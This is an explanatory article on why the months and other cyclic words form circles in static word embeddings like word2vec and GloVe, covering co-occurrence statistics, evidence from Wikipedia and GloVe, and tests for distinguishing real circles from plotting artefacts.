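# Circles of months, weekdays and other cyclic words in static word embeddings

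## What is a static embedding, and why would a circle in one matter?

A static word embedding is a table that gives each word in a vocabulary one fixed list of numbers, its vector, whatever sentence the word appears in. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe build these tables from large bodies of text, using only how often words appear near each other. In some of the tables, the vectors for the twelve months lie on a circle in calendar order, with December next to January. Nobody gives the programs a calendar, and they do no calendar arithmetic. Similar circles appear in large language models, some of which can do calendar arithmetic, and researchers disagree about why those circles are there.

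The word "static" distinguishes these embeddings from the vectors in language models such as GPT-2 or Llama, which pass text through a stack of layers and hold a vector for every token (a word or a piece of one) at each layer. That vector, called an activation, depends on the surrounding sentence, so the month "May" and the verb "may" can have quite different activations. In a static embedding built from lower-cased text, they share one vector. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, left May out when they computed the axes for their plots of the months, because the verb distorts its position. Static embeddings dominated language processing before contextual models arrived. They remain attractive where memory or processor time is short, as *StaRSE* (2026), a paper on Russian sentence embeddings, points out.

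### From text to counts

A static embedding starts from counts of how often words appear near each other. Suppose the count uses a window of two words to each side, which moves along the text. In "rain fell from January to February", the window around "January" covers "fell", "from", "to" and "February", so January and February co-occur once. Over billions of words, this gives a large square table of co-occurrence counts. Karkada and colleagues used 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia and a window of sixteen words to each side. They gave closer words more weight, so an adjacent word counted sixteen times as much as one sixteen places away. Their results did not depend strongly on these choices.

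Raw counts mostly reflect how common the words are, and the useful information is in ratios. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, give an example from a corpus of six billion tokens. "Water" appears near "ice" about sixteen times as often as "solid" does, but it is nearly as frequent near "steam", so it does little to distinguish them. "Solid" is rare near both words, but it is 8.9 times as likely near "ice" as near "steam".

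The standard ratio compares a pair with chance. Write $P_{ij}$ for the probability that a co-occurring pair consists of words $i$ and $j$, and $P_i$ for the overall probability of word $i$. If words fell independently of each other, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, is the logarithm of how far the real figure departs from that:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j)=\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

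Karkada and colleagues work with a close relative, the normalized co-occurrence matrix $M^*$, which divides the excess over chance by the average of the observed and the chance value:

$$M^*_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

Suppose a text yields 100 million pairs and each word in the example appears in 100,000 of them. We would then expect any two of these words to co-occur 100 times by chance.

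| Pair | Co-occurrences | Ratio to chance | PMI | M* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, February | 300 | 3 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| January, August | 150 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| January, an unrelated word | 50 | 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.67 |
| January, a word never near it | 0 | 0 | −∞ | −2 |

When two words co-occur about as often as chance predicts, the two measures are almost equal, since PMI is $M^*$ plus a correction of about $(M^*)^3/12$. They differ much more at extreme ratios. A pair that co-occurs a thousand times as often as chance predicts has a PMI of 6.9, while $M^*$ always stays between −2 and 2. This bound is useful in practice because most pairs of words in a large vocabulary never co-occur, so their PMI is minus infinity.

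### From counts to vectors

An embedding compresses such a table by replacing each word's row of tens of thousands of entries with a vector of a few hundred numbers. These numbers are chosen so that inner products between vectors reproduce the table as well as possible. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. It is large when the vectors are long and point the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposing directions, so it can serve as a measure of similarity.

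The best-known version of word2vec goes through the text one word-context pair at a time, without building the table. It keeps two vectors per word, $w$ for the word itself and $c$ for the word as context for another word. For every real pair, it draws $k$ random context words to make fake pairs. Training adjusts the vectors so that $\sigma(w\cdot c)$ is high for real pairs and low for fake ones, where $\sigma$ maps the inner product to a value between 0 and 1.

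In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where this procedure leads. Collect all the terms that involve one particular pair. Let $a$ be the number of times the pair really occurs, $b$ the number of times it should turn up among the fakes ($k$ times the chance count), and $x$ the inner product $w\cdot c$. The pair contributes

$$a\log\sigma(x)+b\log\sigma(-x)$$

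to the quantity that training maximizes. At the maximum the derivative vanishes, so $a\,\sigma(-x)=b\,\sigma(x)$. Since $\sigma(x)/\sigma(-x)=e^x$, it follows that

$$w\cdot c=\log\frac{a}{b}=\mathrm{PMI}-\log k$$

With one fake per real pair, the best inner product for January and February in the table above is log(300/100), or 1.10, which equals their PMI. So word2vec factorizes a PMI table, shifted by a constant, without computing the table explicitly.

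The proof assumes vectors long enough for every inner product to reach its best value independently of the others. Real vectors are much shorter. Levy and Goldberg used vectors of at most 1,000 numbers for a vocabulary of 189,533 words. At that length training can't fit every pair of words exactly, and it leaves larger errors on rare pairs than on frequent ones. With 1,000 numbers per word, their trained models were within 6 to 7.4 per cent of the theoretical optimum, depending on $k$. With 100 numbers, the gap reached 39 per cent in the worst case.

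GloVe does build the table first. It then looks for vectors and per-word constants $b_i$ and $\tilde b_j$ that satisfy

$$w_i\cdot\tilde w_j+b_i+\tilde b_j=\log X_{ij}$$

where $X_{ij}$ is the count for words $i$ and $j$ and $\tilde w_j$ is again a context vector. If the constants absorb how common each word is, what remains for the inner product to match is PMI, give or take a constant. Pennington and colleagues fit only the non-zero counts and give less weight to those below 100.

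Both equations concern the product of a word vector and a context vector, but the shape the months form depends on the word vectors' positions relative to one another. Karkada and colleagues connect the two using their earlier result that word2vec's training approximates a least-squares fit of a single set of vectors to $M^*$. The inner product of the vectors for January and February is then about as close to their entry in $M^*$ as the dimension allows. Anyone who knows the pair counts can therefore approximate the geometry without training a model.

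In static embeddings, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". Pair counts can explain this analogy structure. Korchinski, Bahri and Karkada (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, start from the observation that it already appears in the strongest patterns (the top eigenvectors) of the co-occurrence table, and they derive it from a simple model of how attributes such as sex and royalty affect which words appear together.

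### What "the months lie on a circle" means

Twelve vectors of 300 numbers each cannot be drawn directly, so "circle" needs a definition that someone can check. One tool for this is the Gram matrix, the table of inner products between all pairs of vectors in a set, which here is 12 by 12. It determines all the distances between the vectors, because the squared distance between two vectors $u$ and $v$ is $u\cdot u+v\cdot v-2\,u\cdot v$. Two sets of vectors with the same Gram matrix therefore have the same shape and can differ only by a rotation or a reflection.

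Principal components are axes for viewing that shape. To find them, we first subtract the average of the twelve vectors from each one. The first principal component is the direction along which the centred vectors vary most. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on, up to at most eleven directions for twelve centred points. A typical plot of the months shows only their coordinates along the first two.

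The months lie on a circle if two of these coordinates behave like a cosine and a sine of calendar position. Number the months $m=0$ for January to $m=11$ for December. Then, up to rotation and reflection, the two coordinates of month $m$ should be close to

$$r\cos\frac{2\pi m}{12},\qquad r\sin\frac{2\pi m}{12}$$

for some radius $r$. Neighbouring months stand 30 degrees apart and January sits opposite July. Within this plane the inner product of two months depends only on the gap between them: about $0.87\,r^2$ for neighbours, zero at a gap of three months, and $-r^2$ at six. December and January are as similar as June and July, which rules out a straight line, where the last month would be the farthest from the first. For weekdays the same formula holds with 7 in place of 12.

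This is a claim about two coordinates out of a possible eleven. The others can carry further structure, and often do.

### Two explanations for the same shape

The months became a matter of dispute in 2024, when *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reported circles of weekdays and months in the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and evidence that some models use such circles to answer questions like "Four months from January is". These questions need modular arithmetic, which is addition that wraps around at a fixed number, as on a clock face. A circle suits this arithmetic because moving on four months is a rotation by 120 degrees, and a network that has the cosines and sines of two angles can compute those of their sum with formulas such as $\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$. Small networks trained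 only on modular addition develop circles and calculate with them. It was natural to suppose that language models also arrange the months in a circle because it helps with the arithmetic.

The other explanation is that the cyclic pattern is already in the text. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, counted month names in Wikipedia articles and found that January co-occurs more often with February and December than with August. If that pattern holds all the way round the year, any method that turns pair counts into inner products will place neighbouring months near each other, including December and January, which completes the circle. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, distinguish small arithmetic networks, whose task is itself a cyclic operation, from networks trained on ordinary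 text, which happens to have cyclic statistics.

It is hard to tell from a language model whether a circle of months comes from the text or from the model's use of the circle, because the model learns from text in which the months co-occur cyclically and also has dozens of layers that could use a circle. Even the input embedding layer, the table that turns each token into a vector, is doubtful evidence, because training adjusts it together with all the layers above.

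A static embedding has only the first ingredient. Training one takes plenty of calculation, but none of it is calculation with months, because the only target is whether, or how often, two words occur near each other. No later processing, such as further network layers, takes the vectors as input to produce an answer. One sound case of the months forming a circle in a static embedding would therefore show that a circle can form without anything computing with it.

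Finding a circle in word2vec doesn't rule out that other circles come from computation, and some plainly do. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition with each pair of numbers appearing only once in the data, so there were no co-occurrence statistics to learn from. The network's embeddings still formed a circle. When they kept only the sine and cosine coordinates of the embeddings, the network answered 94 per cent of problems correctly. When they removed just those coordinates, accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 3. Text statistics and arithmetic may each be enough to produce a circle, so finding one in a language model is not enough alone to identify which produced it.

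The origin of a circle also doesn't determine whether a model uses it. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, caution separately that data statistics can produce such geometry and that a model can have a circle it doesn't use in its calculation. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, describe such an unused circle in Llama-3.1-8B, which has a circle of months but finds six months after August by way of 6 + 8 = 14. It is also consistent to hold, as Karkada and colleagues do, that the circles originate in the statistics of language and that models use them when they compute.

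## Which cyclic words form circles in static embeddings, and which do not?

Months form a circle, at least in vectors computed from Wikipedia. Two research groups found it there, one of them using only 17 million words of text. In a popular set of GloVe vectors, which Stanford researchers trained partly on news, the months do not form an ordered circle. No one seems to have published evidence of a weekday circle in a static embedding, and hardly anyone has looked at hours, seasons or colours.

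### Months and dates in Wikipedia

Karkada and colleagues started from the November 2023 copy of English Wikipedia. They put it in lower case, dropped articles of fewer than 200 words and kept the 25,000 most frequent words, which left 2.72 billion words in 3.37 million articles. With their sixteen-word window they computed $M^*$ for every pair in this vocabulary and then found the table's eigenvectors. Each eigenvector is a pattern with one number for every word, and its eigenvalue measures how strong the pattern is in the table. The coordinates of word $i$ are

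$$W_{i\mu}=\Phi_{i\mu}\sqrt{|\lambda_\mu|}$$

where $\Phi_{i\mu}$ is the word's entry in the $\mu$-th strongest pattern and $\lambda_\mu$ is that pattern's eigenvalue.

These vectors come from diagonalizing $M^*$, not from running word2vec. This seems a reasonable shortcut because word2vec's training approximately fits the same matrix, but it matters when comparing these vectors with released ones, which come from actual training runs.

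The absolute value in the formula could also be a problem, because about half of the patterns in the Wikipedia table have negative eigenvalues. The formula makes these positive, so the inner products match a modified version of $M^*$. Karkada and colleagues plotted the months in the original and modified versions. In both, co-occurrence depended mainly on the gap between two months, so the change of sign doesn't create the cyclic pattern.

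In the first two principal components, the months form a circle in calendar order, close to the curve that the theory predicts from the counts. In three dimensions, the circle bends into a saddle because the third component rises and falls twice over the year.

Karkada and colleagues then rebuilt the vectors with every date phrase, such as "January 1", treated as a single word. The 365 dates trace Lissajous curves, in which both coordinates are sine waves, possibly of different frequencies. Two once-a-year waves give a circle, and a once-a-year wave plotted against a twice-a-year wave can give a figure of eight. Either way the curve closes, with December 31 next to January 1.

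I find no better picture of the effect than this one.

The method treats "April 30" and "May 1" as unrelated words, so the smooth transition between months must come from the counts. The number in "May 1" also distinguishes the month from the verb "may". A ring is much less likely to appear by chance with 365 points than with twelve.

The method doesn't turn every series into a loop. In vectors from the same corpus, the years from 1700 to 2020 form an open curve with kinks at the two world wars. Karkada and colleagues attribute the kinks to the large number of Wikipedia articles about the wars.

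Storan and colleagues repeated the month test on text8, a cleaned extract of Wikipedia with 17 million words, about 160 times smaller than the previous corpus. Each month appears only about 3,000 times. They used the same window and formula for $M^*$, but computed and factorized the table for the twelve months alone.

If co-occurrence depended only on the gap between months, the eigenvalues would come in equal pairs, one for the cosine and one for the sine of each wave. The once-a-year pair was actually 2.17 and 1.59, and the twice-a-year pair was 0.88 and 0.76. Coordinates grow with the square root of the eigenvalue, so the months form an oval about 17 per cent longer than it is wide. Its two axes are still close to pure once-a-year waves, which account for 99 per cent of the first eigenvector and 86 per cent of the second, compared with about 17 per cent for a random direction.

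The median step from one month to the next is 31 degrees, against an ideal of 30. In the twice-a-year plane, it is 66 degrees, against an ideal of 60. Storan and colleagues also replaced each entry in the table with the average of all entries with the same gap, and these averages accounted for 87 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.87).

Their overall score compares each month's vector with an ideal one in the first four components. They built the ideal vectors from the averaged table, rotated them in each plane to best fit the real ones, and took the cosine of the angle between the two. The mean cosine was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the month labels 500 times. 95 per cent of the shuffles scored below about 0.53. The shuffled mean is above zero because rotating the ideal vectors to fit raises the score a little for any arrangement. Since the ideal vectors use averages from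 the same counts, the score measures how nearly cyclic those counts are and doesn't test a prediction made from outside data.

Using only a 12 by 12 table makes this test easier than it may look. In an ordinary embedding, the months share a few hundred dimensions with the whole vocabulary, so a pattern that matters only to twelve words could be lost. Storan and colleagues therefore show only that the month counts in a small text contain the circle. Karkada and colleagues provide the evidence that it remains in an embedding of 25,000 words.

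### The trouble with "May"

"May" is far more common as a verb than as a month, and both uses share one vector. The word occurs 19,115 times in text8, about six times as often as other months. Storan and colleagues kept an occurrence only if the next two words were digits, the word before was a digit, or a neighbouring word was another month. That left 3,129, or 16.4 per cent.

A small calculation shows the damage that the verb does. Suppose April appears near the month of May three times as often as chance predicts, and near the verb exactly as often as chance predicts. The ratio for the combined word is the average of the two, weighted by how common each sense is:

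$$0.164\times3+0.836\times1\approx1.33$$

The PMI drops from 1.10 to 0.28. For a month farther away, with a true ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio is 1.08 and the PMI drops from 0.41 to 0.08. May now has much the same PMI with near and distant months, so there is little to place it between April and June.

With the filter, Storan and colleagues' mean cosine rose from 0.90 to 0.96. Since the mean is over twelve months, May's own cosine rose by about 0.72 if the whole gain came from May. One of the filter's rules keeps "may" when it stands beside another month, which favours the co-occurrences under study. But the circle doesn't depend on the filter, because the mean cosine was already 0.90 without it.

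Karkada and colleagues left May out when choosing their axes but didn't filter the counts. In a language model, context can do the filtering. When Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, is given bare month names, May is out of place among the months in every layer. The distortion fades when the prompt begins "The month of the year is".

### The months in GloVe

The main contrary result comes from a 2026 forum post whose author tested 300-dimensional GloVe vectors from gensim, a Python library. These are the same vectors as Stanford's glove.6B.300d release, according to *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026). They cover 400,000 words and were trained on 6 billion tokens of Wikipedia and the news archive Gigaword, as *World Properties without World Models* (2026) describes.

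The author computed principal components separately for the vectors of the months, the weekdays and the compass directions. The procedure fitted an ellipse, made of a cosine and a sine, to every pair of components at several frequencies and kept the best fit. It could also discard up to 40 per cent of the words as outliers. Even with this forgiving test, the months formed only a loose arc, with most of the calendar order gone. The weekdays weren't really circular either, although the chosen plane held 84.3 per cent of their variance. The compass directions did fairly well.

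The procedure can find circles where they exist. In the activations of Gemma 2B, it found recognizable circles for all three sets, mostly in the right order, although there the author could also pick the best of eighteen layers.

Even the compass result is weaker than it sounds. The plane with the compass circle held 24.6 per cent of the variance. Eight centred points have at most seven principal components, so the top two must hold at least two sevenths of the variance, or 28.6 per cent. If the author used the usual eight directions, the circle is therefore not in the top two components, and some other difference between the words is larger.

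The author blames the small number of dimensions. The theory is exact only if the vectors have at least as many dimensions as the co-occurrence table has independent patterns, and 300 is far too few for 400,000 words. But a circle needs only two of those patterns, the once-a-year cosine and sine, so compressing the table to 300 dimensions doesn't harm the circle as long as it keeps both.

Karkada and colleagues found that moderate compression can even help. They set all co-occurrences between months to the chance level and cut the vectors for a 25,000-word vocabulary to 1,000 dimensions, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. Low-dimensional vectors also reflected the map of US states more faithfully. Their explanation is that many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are also seasonal, so the seasonal pattern is strong across the whole co-occurrence table, and errors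 in a few entries barely affect the strongest patterns.

This is evidence against the author's explanation but doesn't refute it. GloVe has fewer dimensions and a vocabulary sixteen times as large, and its seasonal patterns might not make the top 300. If so, the problem would be their low position among the patterns, and the gap between 300 and full rank would not matter. The compass directions also did better with the same 300 dimensions, so the number alone can't explain which words fail. The explanation could be tested by cutting the Wikipedia vectors to 300 dimensions and checking the months again, or by training GloVe on the same text at several sizes. Neither experiment seems to have been published.

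Another possible explanation, also untested, is that some month names have other meanings. The author looked up each word directly, without filtering out the verb "may" or the other senses of "march" and "august". But a few misplaced months shouldn't disrupt the order of the others, and text8 gave a good circle with the verb included.

News text may pair months differently from an encyclopaedia. For example, reports of quarterly company results could often mention March, June, September and December together, which would add a pattern that repeats every three months. Computing $M^*$ from Gigaword alone would test this.

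GloVe's reduced weight for co-occurrence counts below 100 is another possible explanation, but months are common enough that few of their pairs should have counts that low in 6 billion tokens. Any effect would more likely be indirect, through which patterns in the rest of the vocabulary are captured by the 300 dimensions.

The mathematics also doesn't fully determine the word vectors, because only the products of word and context vectors have to fit the counts. Karkada and colleagues point out that stretching or shearing all the word vectors leaves every product the same if the context vectors undergo the opposite change. They rule out this freedom by assuming a special starting point for training. Stretching could turn a circle into an ellipse or move it down the ranking of principal components. It couldn't change the order of the months around the ring within its own plane, so it doesn't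 easily explain months that appear out of order.

### Weekdays

Static embeddings have no comparable circle of weekdays to the one in language models, where weekdays are the standard example. Gupta and colleagues measured gaps of 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days in Llama-3.1-8B, where even spacing would give 51. Prieto and colleagues did get a ring of weekdays from Wikipedia text, but they used an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input.

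The closest work is older and had a different aim. *The embodiment of amodal symbolic knowledge representations* (Louwerse, Cai and Hu, 2005) mapped spatial and temporal words using latent semantic analysis (LSA). LSA counts how often each word occurs in each paragraph and compresses the counts, typically to 300 numbers per word, so its vectors are also static. *Time after Time in Words* (Louwerse, Raisig and colleagues, 2015) examined whether such statistics contain the order of days, months and years.

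They used two sources. The first was Google's collection of five-word sequences from a trillion words of text. From it they took the logarithm of how often two names occurred within five words of each other. The second was LSA vectors from TASA, a much smaller corpus. They fed both into multidimensional scaling, which places items on a map so that the distances match a table of similarities as well as possible. The two-dimensional maps were as follows.

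| Words | Source | Correlation of first axis with calendar order | What the second axis separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | Google counts | 0.96 | Monday–Thursday from Friday–Sunday |
| Weekdays | LSA | 0.82 | Monday–Thursday from Friday–Sunday |
| Months | Google counts | 0.90 | October–March from April–September |
| Months | LSA | 0.62 | May from the other months |

Louwerse and colleagues did not claim to find a circle, and the weekday figures are evidence against an evenly spaced one. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle and one axis separates Monday to Thursday from Friday to Sunday, the perpendicular axis can have a correlation of at most about 0.35 with calendar order. The measured correlations were 0.96 and 0.82. In these maps, one axis orders the days roughly from Monday to Sunday, and the other separates the early week from the weekend.

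It is harder to tell whether the months in the Google counts form a circle or a horseshoe with a gap between December and January. Either shape could have one axis that separates October–March from April–September, because October–December and January–March are the two ends of the calendar list. On an even circle with that axis, the other axis would correlate with calendar order at up to 0.79, while a horseshoe would give a higher correlation. The measured 0.90 is not far from the circle's maximum but fits the horseshoe somewhat better. These are also log counts with no correction for how common each month is, so they differ from PMI.

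In the LSA map, the second axis separates "May" from the other months. Louwerse and colleagues suspect that the cause is the verb "may", as Karkada and colleagues did eleven years later.

*Textual Data for Time Series Forecasting* (2019) also found a split between working days and the weekend in word vectors from French and British texts. Monday to Friday lay very close together, well away from Saturday and Sunday. Such a split could prevent the days from forming a circle, because it makes Friday more like Monday than like Saturday. Nobody seems to have checked whether this happened to the days of the week in GloVe.

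### Seasons, colours and chords

The same forecasting study found that winter words were grouped together, far from summer words. This fits a yearly cycle, but it fits a line from cold to warm equally well. The names of the four seasons would also make a poor test, because four items have only three possible orders around a circle and a random arrangement would be right one time in three.

The evidence on colours comes from language models. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) compared their representations of colour terms with CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space based on human perception, and found that the two partly align. This comparison does not test whether hues form a circle in a static embedding. There seems to be no test at all for hours of the day.

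Chords aren't words, but they provide better evidence. Musicians arrange the twelve major chords on a circle of fifths, where each step goes up seven semitones (C, G, D and so on) and the twelfth step returns to C. Chords a fifth apart often follow each other, so neighbours on this circle should co-occur more often than other pairs. Storan and colleagues counted 24,374 chords in 371 Bach chorales and factorized the co-occurrence table for the 24 major and minor chords. The result matched the predicted circles with a mean cosine of 0.98, compared with 0.40 for shuffled labels.

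Others obtained similar results with learned vectors. In *Chord Embeddings* (2021), the arrangement of chords along the first two principal components resembles the circle of fifths for major chords, minor chords and two kinds of seventh chord. *Emergent Tonal Structure in Learned Chord Embeddings* (2026) measured how far the order of the chords departs from the circle, and generally found a clearer circle in models trained on data augmented with altered copies.

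Chuan, Agres and Herremans (2018), in *From Context to Concept*, trained word2vec on short slices of music from eight genres and inferred an implicit circle of fifths from the distances between pairs of chords. This is weaker evidence than a measured circle, but it comes from an actual word2vec training run, unlike the evidence so far for the Wikipedia months.

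## Could the circle be an artefact of how the vectors are plotted?

A round plot is weak evidence of a circle on its own, because vectors that contain no calendar information can also look round. The words are much less likely to fall in the right order by chance. But a series with two ends, such as the years from 1700 to 2020, also keeps its order and curves when plotted. A circle differs in that its last word is as close to its first as other neighbours are to each other.

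### Roundness and order

If all twelve months were equally similar, their vectors would form a regular simplex, in which every point is the same distance from every other. The variance would be the same in every direction, so for $n$ words any plane through the centre would hold $2/(n-1)$ of it, which is 18 per cent for twelve months and 33 per cent for seven days. In real data, small random differences in the counts make the variance slightly larger in some directions, so the top two components give a more or less random plane. The points spread about equally in both directions and look roughly round, but their order is scrambled.

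One plane through this simplex shows the months as a perfect circle in calendar order, and another shows them as a perfect circle in alphabetical order. An analyst who searches for a plane that shows the calendar circle will therefore always find one.

Order is better evidence when the analyst has no such freedom. If we fix one word on a ring of $n$ words, the others can follow it in $(n-1)!$ orders. Mirror images count as the same order, so there are $(n-1)!/2$ cyclic orders, or 360 for weekdays and 19,958,400 for months. If the labels have nothing to do with the positions, each order is equally likely.

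| Chance of a correct order by luck | Weekdays | Months |
|---|---|---|
| One plane, fixed in advance | 0.28% | 1 in 20 million |
| Best of ten planes | 2.7% | 1 in 2 million |
| Best of ten planes, allowing one swap of neighbours | 20% | 1 in 150,000 |

The last two rows treat the ten planes as independent. Planes from the same data usually aren't, but the chance for the best of ten is at most ten times the chance for one, so for weekdays it is at most 2.8 per cent. An analyst could also search more than ten planes. Seven centred points have six principal components, which make fifteen pairs, and in a language model the analyst can repeat the search at every layer.

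Leaving out awkward words makes the right order even more likely to appear by chance. The GloVe test allowed two of the seven days to be dropped. There are 21 ways to do that, and the remaining five days have only twelve cyclic orders, so a random arrangement contains on average 1.75 sets of five days in the right order. Dropping May from the months matters much less, because the other eleven still have 1,814,400 possible cyclic orders.

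Comparison with random labels is also a weak test. Suppose the vectors carry only the difference between working days and the weekend, so that Saturday and Sunday sit together and the order is otherwise random. Only 120 cyclic orders are then possible, and the chance of a correct week in one plane rises to 0.83 per cent. The best of ten such planes would show the correct order 8 per cent of the time. A correct order in one plot is therefore not enough evidence for a weekday circle, but a correct order of all twelve months is very hard to attribute to chance.

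### Why a series with two ends also bends

Archaeologists, ecologists and psychologists have all tried to recover an order from a table of similarities and found the items in the right order, but along a curve. Statisticians call this the horseshoe effect. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, found it in the votes of the United States House of Representatives. Using 401 members and 669 votes from 2005, they measured the distance between two members by how often the two disagreed. Multidimensional scaling gave two horseshoes, one for each party, with members ordered roughly by ideology.

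Three words are enough to show why the bend appears. Suppose each word has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.37 with its neighbour and 0.14 with a word two places away. The squared distance between two words is 2 minus twice their similarity, so neighbours are 1.12 apart and the outer two are 1.32 apart. If the words lay on a straight line, the outer two would be 2.25 apart. The words therefore form a triangle, with an angle of 72 degrees at the middle word instead of 180.

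For a long series, Diaconis and colleagues worked out the shape. They placed the items evenly from 0 to 1 and let similarity fall off exponentially with distance. At position $x$, the first two components are approximately proportional to

$$\sin\big(3.67\,(x-\tfrac12)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \cos\big(6.39\,(x-\tfrac12)\big)$$

up to a constant, with eigenvalues of about 0.07 and 0.02. The first wave makes 0.58 of a turn over the whole series, so it climbs almost from end to end. The second makes just over one turn and is low at both ends and high in the middle. Plotted against each other, they draw a horseshoe. On a circle, both waves would complete exactly one turn and have equal eigenvalues.

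Karkada and colleagues derive the same kind of curve for historical years. Their formula has a parameter for how quickly co-occurrence falls off with time, and at the matching value it gives the same two waves as the model of the House. They also note that the shape hardly depends on the start and end years chosen. A year is therefore at the top of the curve because it is in the middle of the chosen range, not because of anything that happened in it.

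Biologists have disagreed about what causes the horseshoe. Morton, Toran and colleagues (2017), in *Uncovering the Horseshoe Effect in Microbial Analyses*, attribute it to saturation, meaning that distances stop growing once two samples have nothing in common. In their simulated table, each sample contains ten species and shares nine with the next sample, so samples ten or more places apart share none and are all equally distant. But Shah, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic analysis on the horse-shoe-like effect in PCA plots of scRNA-seq data*, simulated a similar table in which no distance saturated, and the horseshoe still appeared.

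The arithmetic supports Shah and colleagues. Before saturation, the squared distance in such a table grows in proportion to the number of steps, so items four steps apart are only twice as far from each other as neighbours are. The series therefore bends from the start, and saturation increases the bend.

Both groups think the horseshoe is meaningful. Morton and colleagues found that 88 soil samples were arranged along the curve by acidity. Shah and colleagues got no horseshoe when they replaced the gradual series with separate blocks, where each group of cells had its own active genes. A horseshoe is therefore good evidence of an underlying order, but its bend does not show that the order is cyclic.

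The same caution applies to the sine waves in the components. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses work by Maxwell Shinn in which principal component analysis produces oscillating components from smooth neuroscience signals that don't oscillate. Waves in the month vectors show that similarity changes smoothly along the calendar, but not that the sequence loops from December back to January.

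### Does December meet January?

It is safest to check whether the circle is an artefact of plotting in the co-occurrence table or the full vectors, because summary figures may not show a single break in the circle.

An imaginary open series of twelve words shows how much the summary figures can miss. Similarity is 0.61 between neighbours and 0.37 at two steps, and it keeps falling by the same factor to 0.004 between the first word and the last. The summary figures for this series are close to those that Storan and colleagues measured for the months in text8.

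| Measure | Exact circle | Open series | Months in text8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First eigenvalue divided by second | 1 | 1.45 | 1.36 |
| Share of a once-round wave in components 1 and 2 | 100%, 100% | 90%, 99% | 99%, 86% |
| Variation explained by averages for each cyclic gap | 100% | 89% | 87% |
| Median angle between neighbours | 30° | 29° | 31° |

In the plot of the open series, the last word is more than 90 degrees from the first. The median over twelve steps and the cyclic averages both hide this gap, because eleven of the twelve neighbouring pairs are normal. The shuffled-label test has the same weakness, since words in the right order along a horseshoe would also fit far better than shuffled ones. None of these measures alone could rule out that the months form an open curve rather than a closed circle.

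Other evidence does show that the year forms a closed loop. If the months formed an open series, December would co-occur with January less often than any other month, but in Prieto and colleagues' counts it does so more often than August. Karkada and colleagues plotted the normalized co-occurrence of the months against the gap between them, along with its spread from month to month. The co-occurrence followed a curve that wraps around the year, and a missing link between December and January would have widened the spread at a gap of one month. The curve of 365 dates also closes.

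### What "curved" means for twelve points

Each coordinate of a month is linear, because we calculate it by taking the inner product of the month's centred vector with one fixed vector. One coordinate might run from winter to summer and the other from spring to autumn. The circle is a relation between the two coordinates, $x^2+y^2\approx r^2$, which holds for all twelve months.

A static embedding also has no intermediate points, such as a vector for the middle of January, so a polygon with twelve corners describes the data as well as a circle does. The word "curved" can then refer only to the pattern of distances between months. On a circle of radius 1, adjacent months are 0.52 apart and months six steps apart are 2 apart. On a straight line with the same spacing, six steps would cover 3.1.

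A linear map can also send the twelve month vectors to any twelve positions on a page, including the hours of a clock face in any order, unless the vectors lie in fewer than eleven dimensions. So if an analyst trains a linear readout to place the months on a circle and then plots those same months, the plot is not evidence that the vectors themselves form a circle. Karkada and colleagues ran into the same problem when they trained a readout to recover the date from the vectors of 60 years and tested it on 60 others. Once the readout could use as many components as there were training years, its error fell to zero on those years and peaked on the others.

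A circle is less likely to appear by chance when the cycle contains more words. If 365 dates were all equally similar, a plane would hold only about 0.5 per cent of their variance. On an even circle, neighbouring dates are just under one degree apart, so a break at New Year would be easy to see. An analyst can also choose the plane using half of the dates and check where the other half fall.

With enough points, an analyst can even test for a loop without a plot. *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data* (Grande and Meilă, 2026) starts from a method called persistent cohomology. In one common version, the analyst links every pair of points closer than some threshold and fills in each triangle whose three sides are linked. A real loop leaves a hole that stays open over a wide range of thresholds. Twelve evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 form a loop at a threshold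 of 0.52, and the hole doesn't fill until 1.73. Words that are all equally similar to one another never form a loop, because all their links appear at the same threshold.

This test does not show what a loop represents. Grande and Meilă give the example of brain recordings, where a loop might follow the direction of an animal's head, the direction of its movement or something unrelated. Their method compares the loop with a list of candidate angles that the researcher supplies. For date phrases, the list could include the day of the month as well as the day of the year, since "January 1" and "February 1" share a number.

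### Checks for a claimed circle

Together, the studies of months in Wikipedia pass all five checks. The compass circle in GloVe fails the fourth because its author chose the best-fitting pair of components.

- The words follow the right cyclic order, and the analyst reports any that are out of place. Sets as small as the weekdays need a second corpus or method to back them up.
- The last word is as close to the first as other neighbours are to each other, in the counts or in the full vectors.
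- The real labels fit much better than shuffled ones, with every search for a plane and every removal of outliers repeated for each shuffle.
- The analyst fixes the plane before looking at the labels, usually as the first two principal components, or says how many planes were tried.
- The analyst names every word left out or filtered, and gives the result with those words included where possible.

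## How can pair counts alone put the months on a circle?

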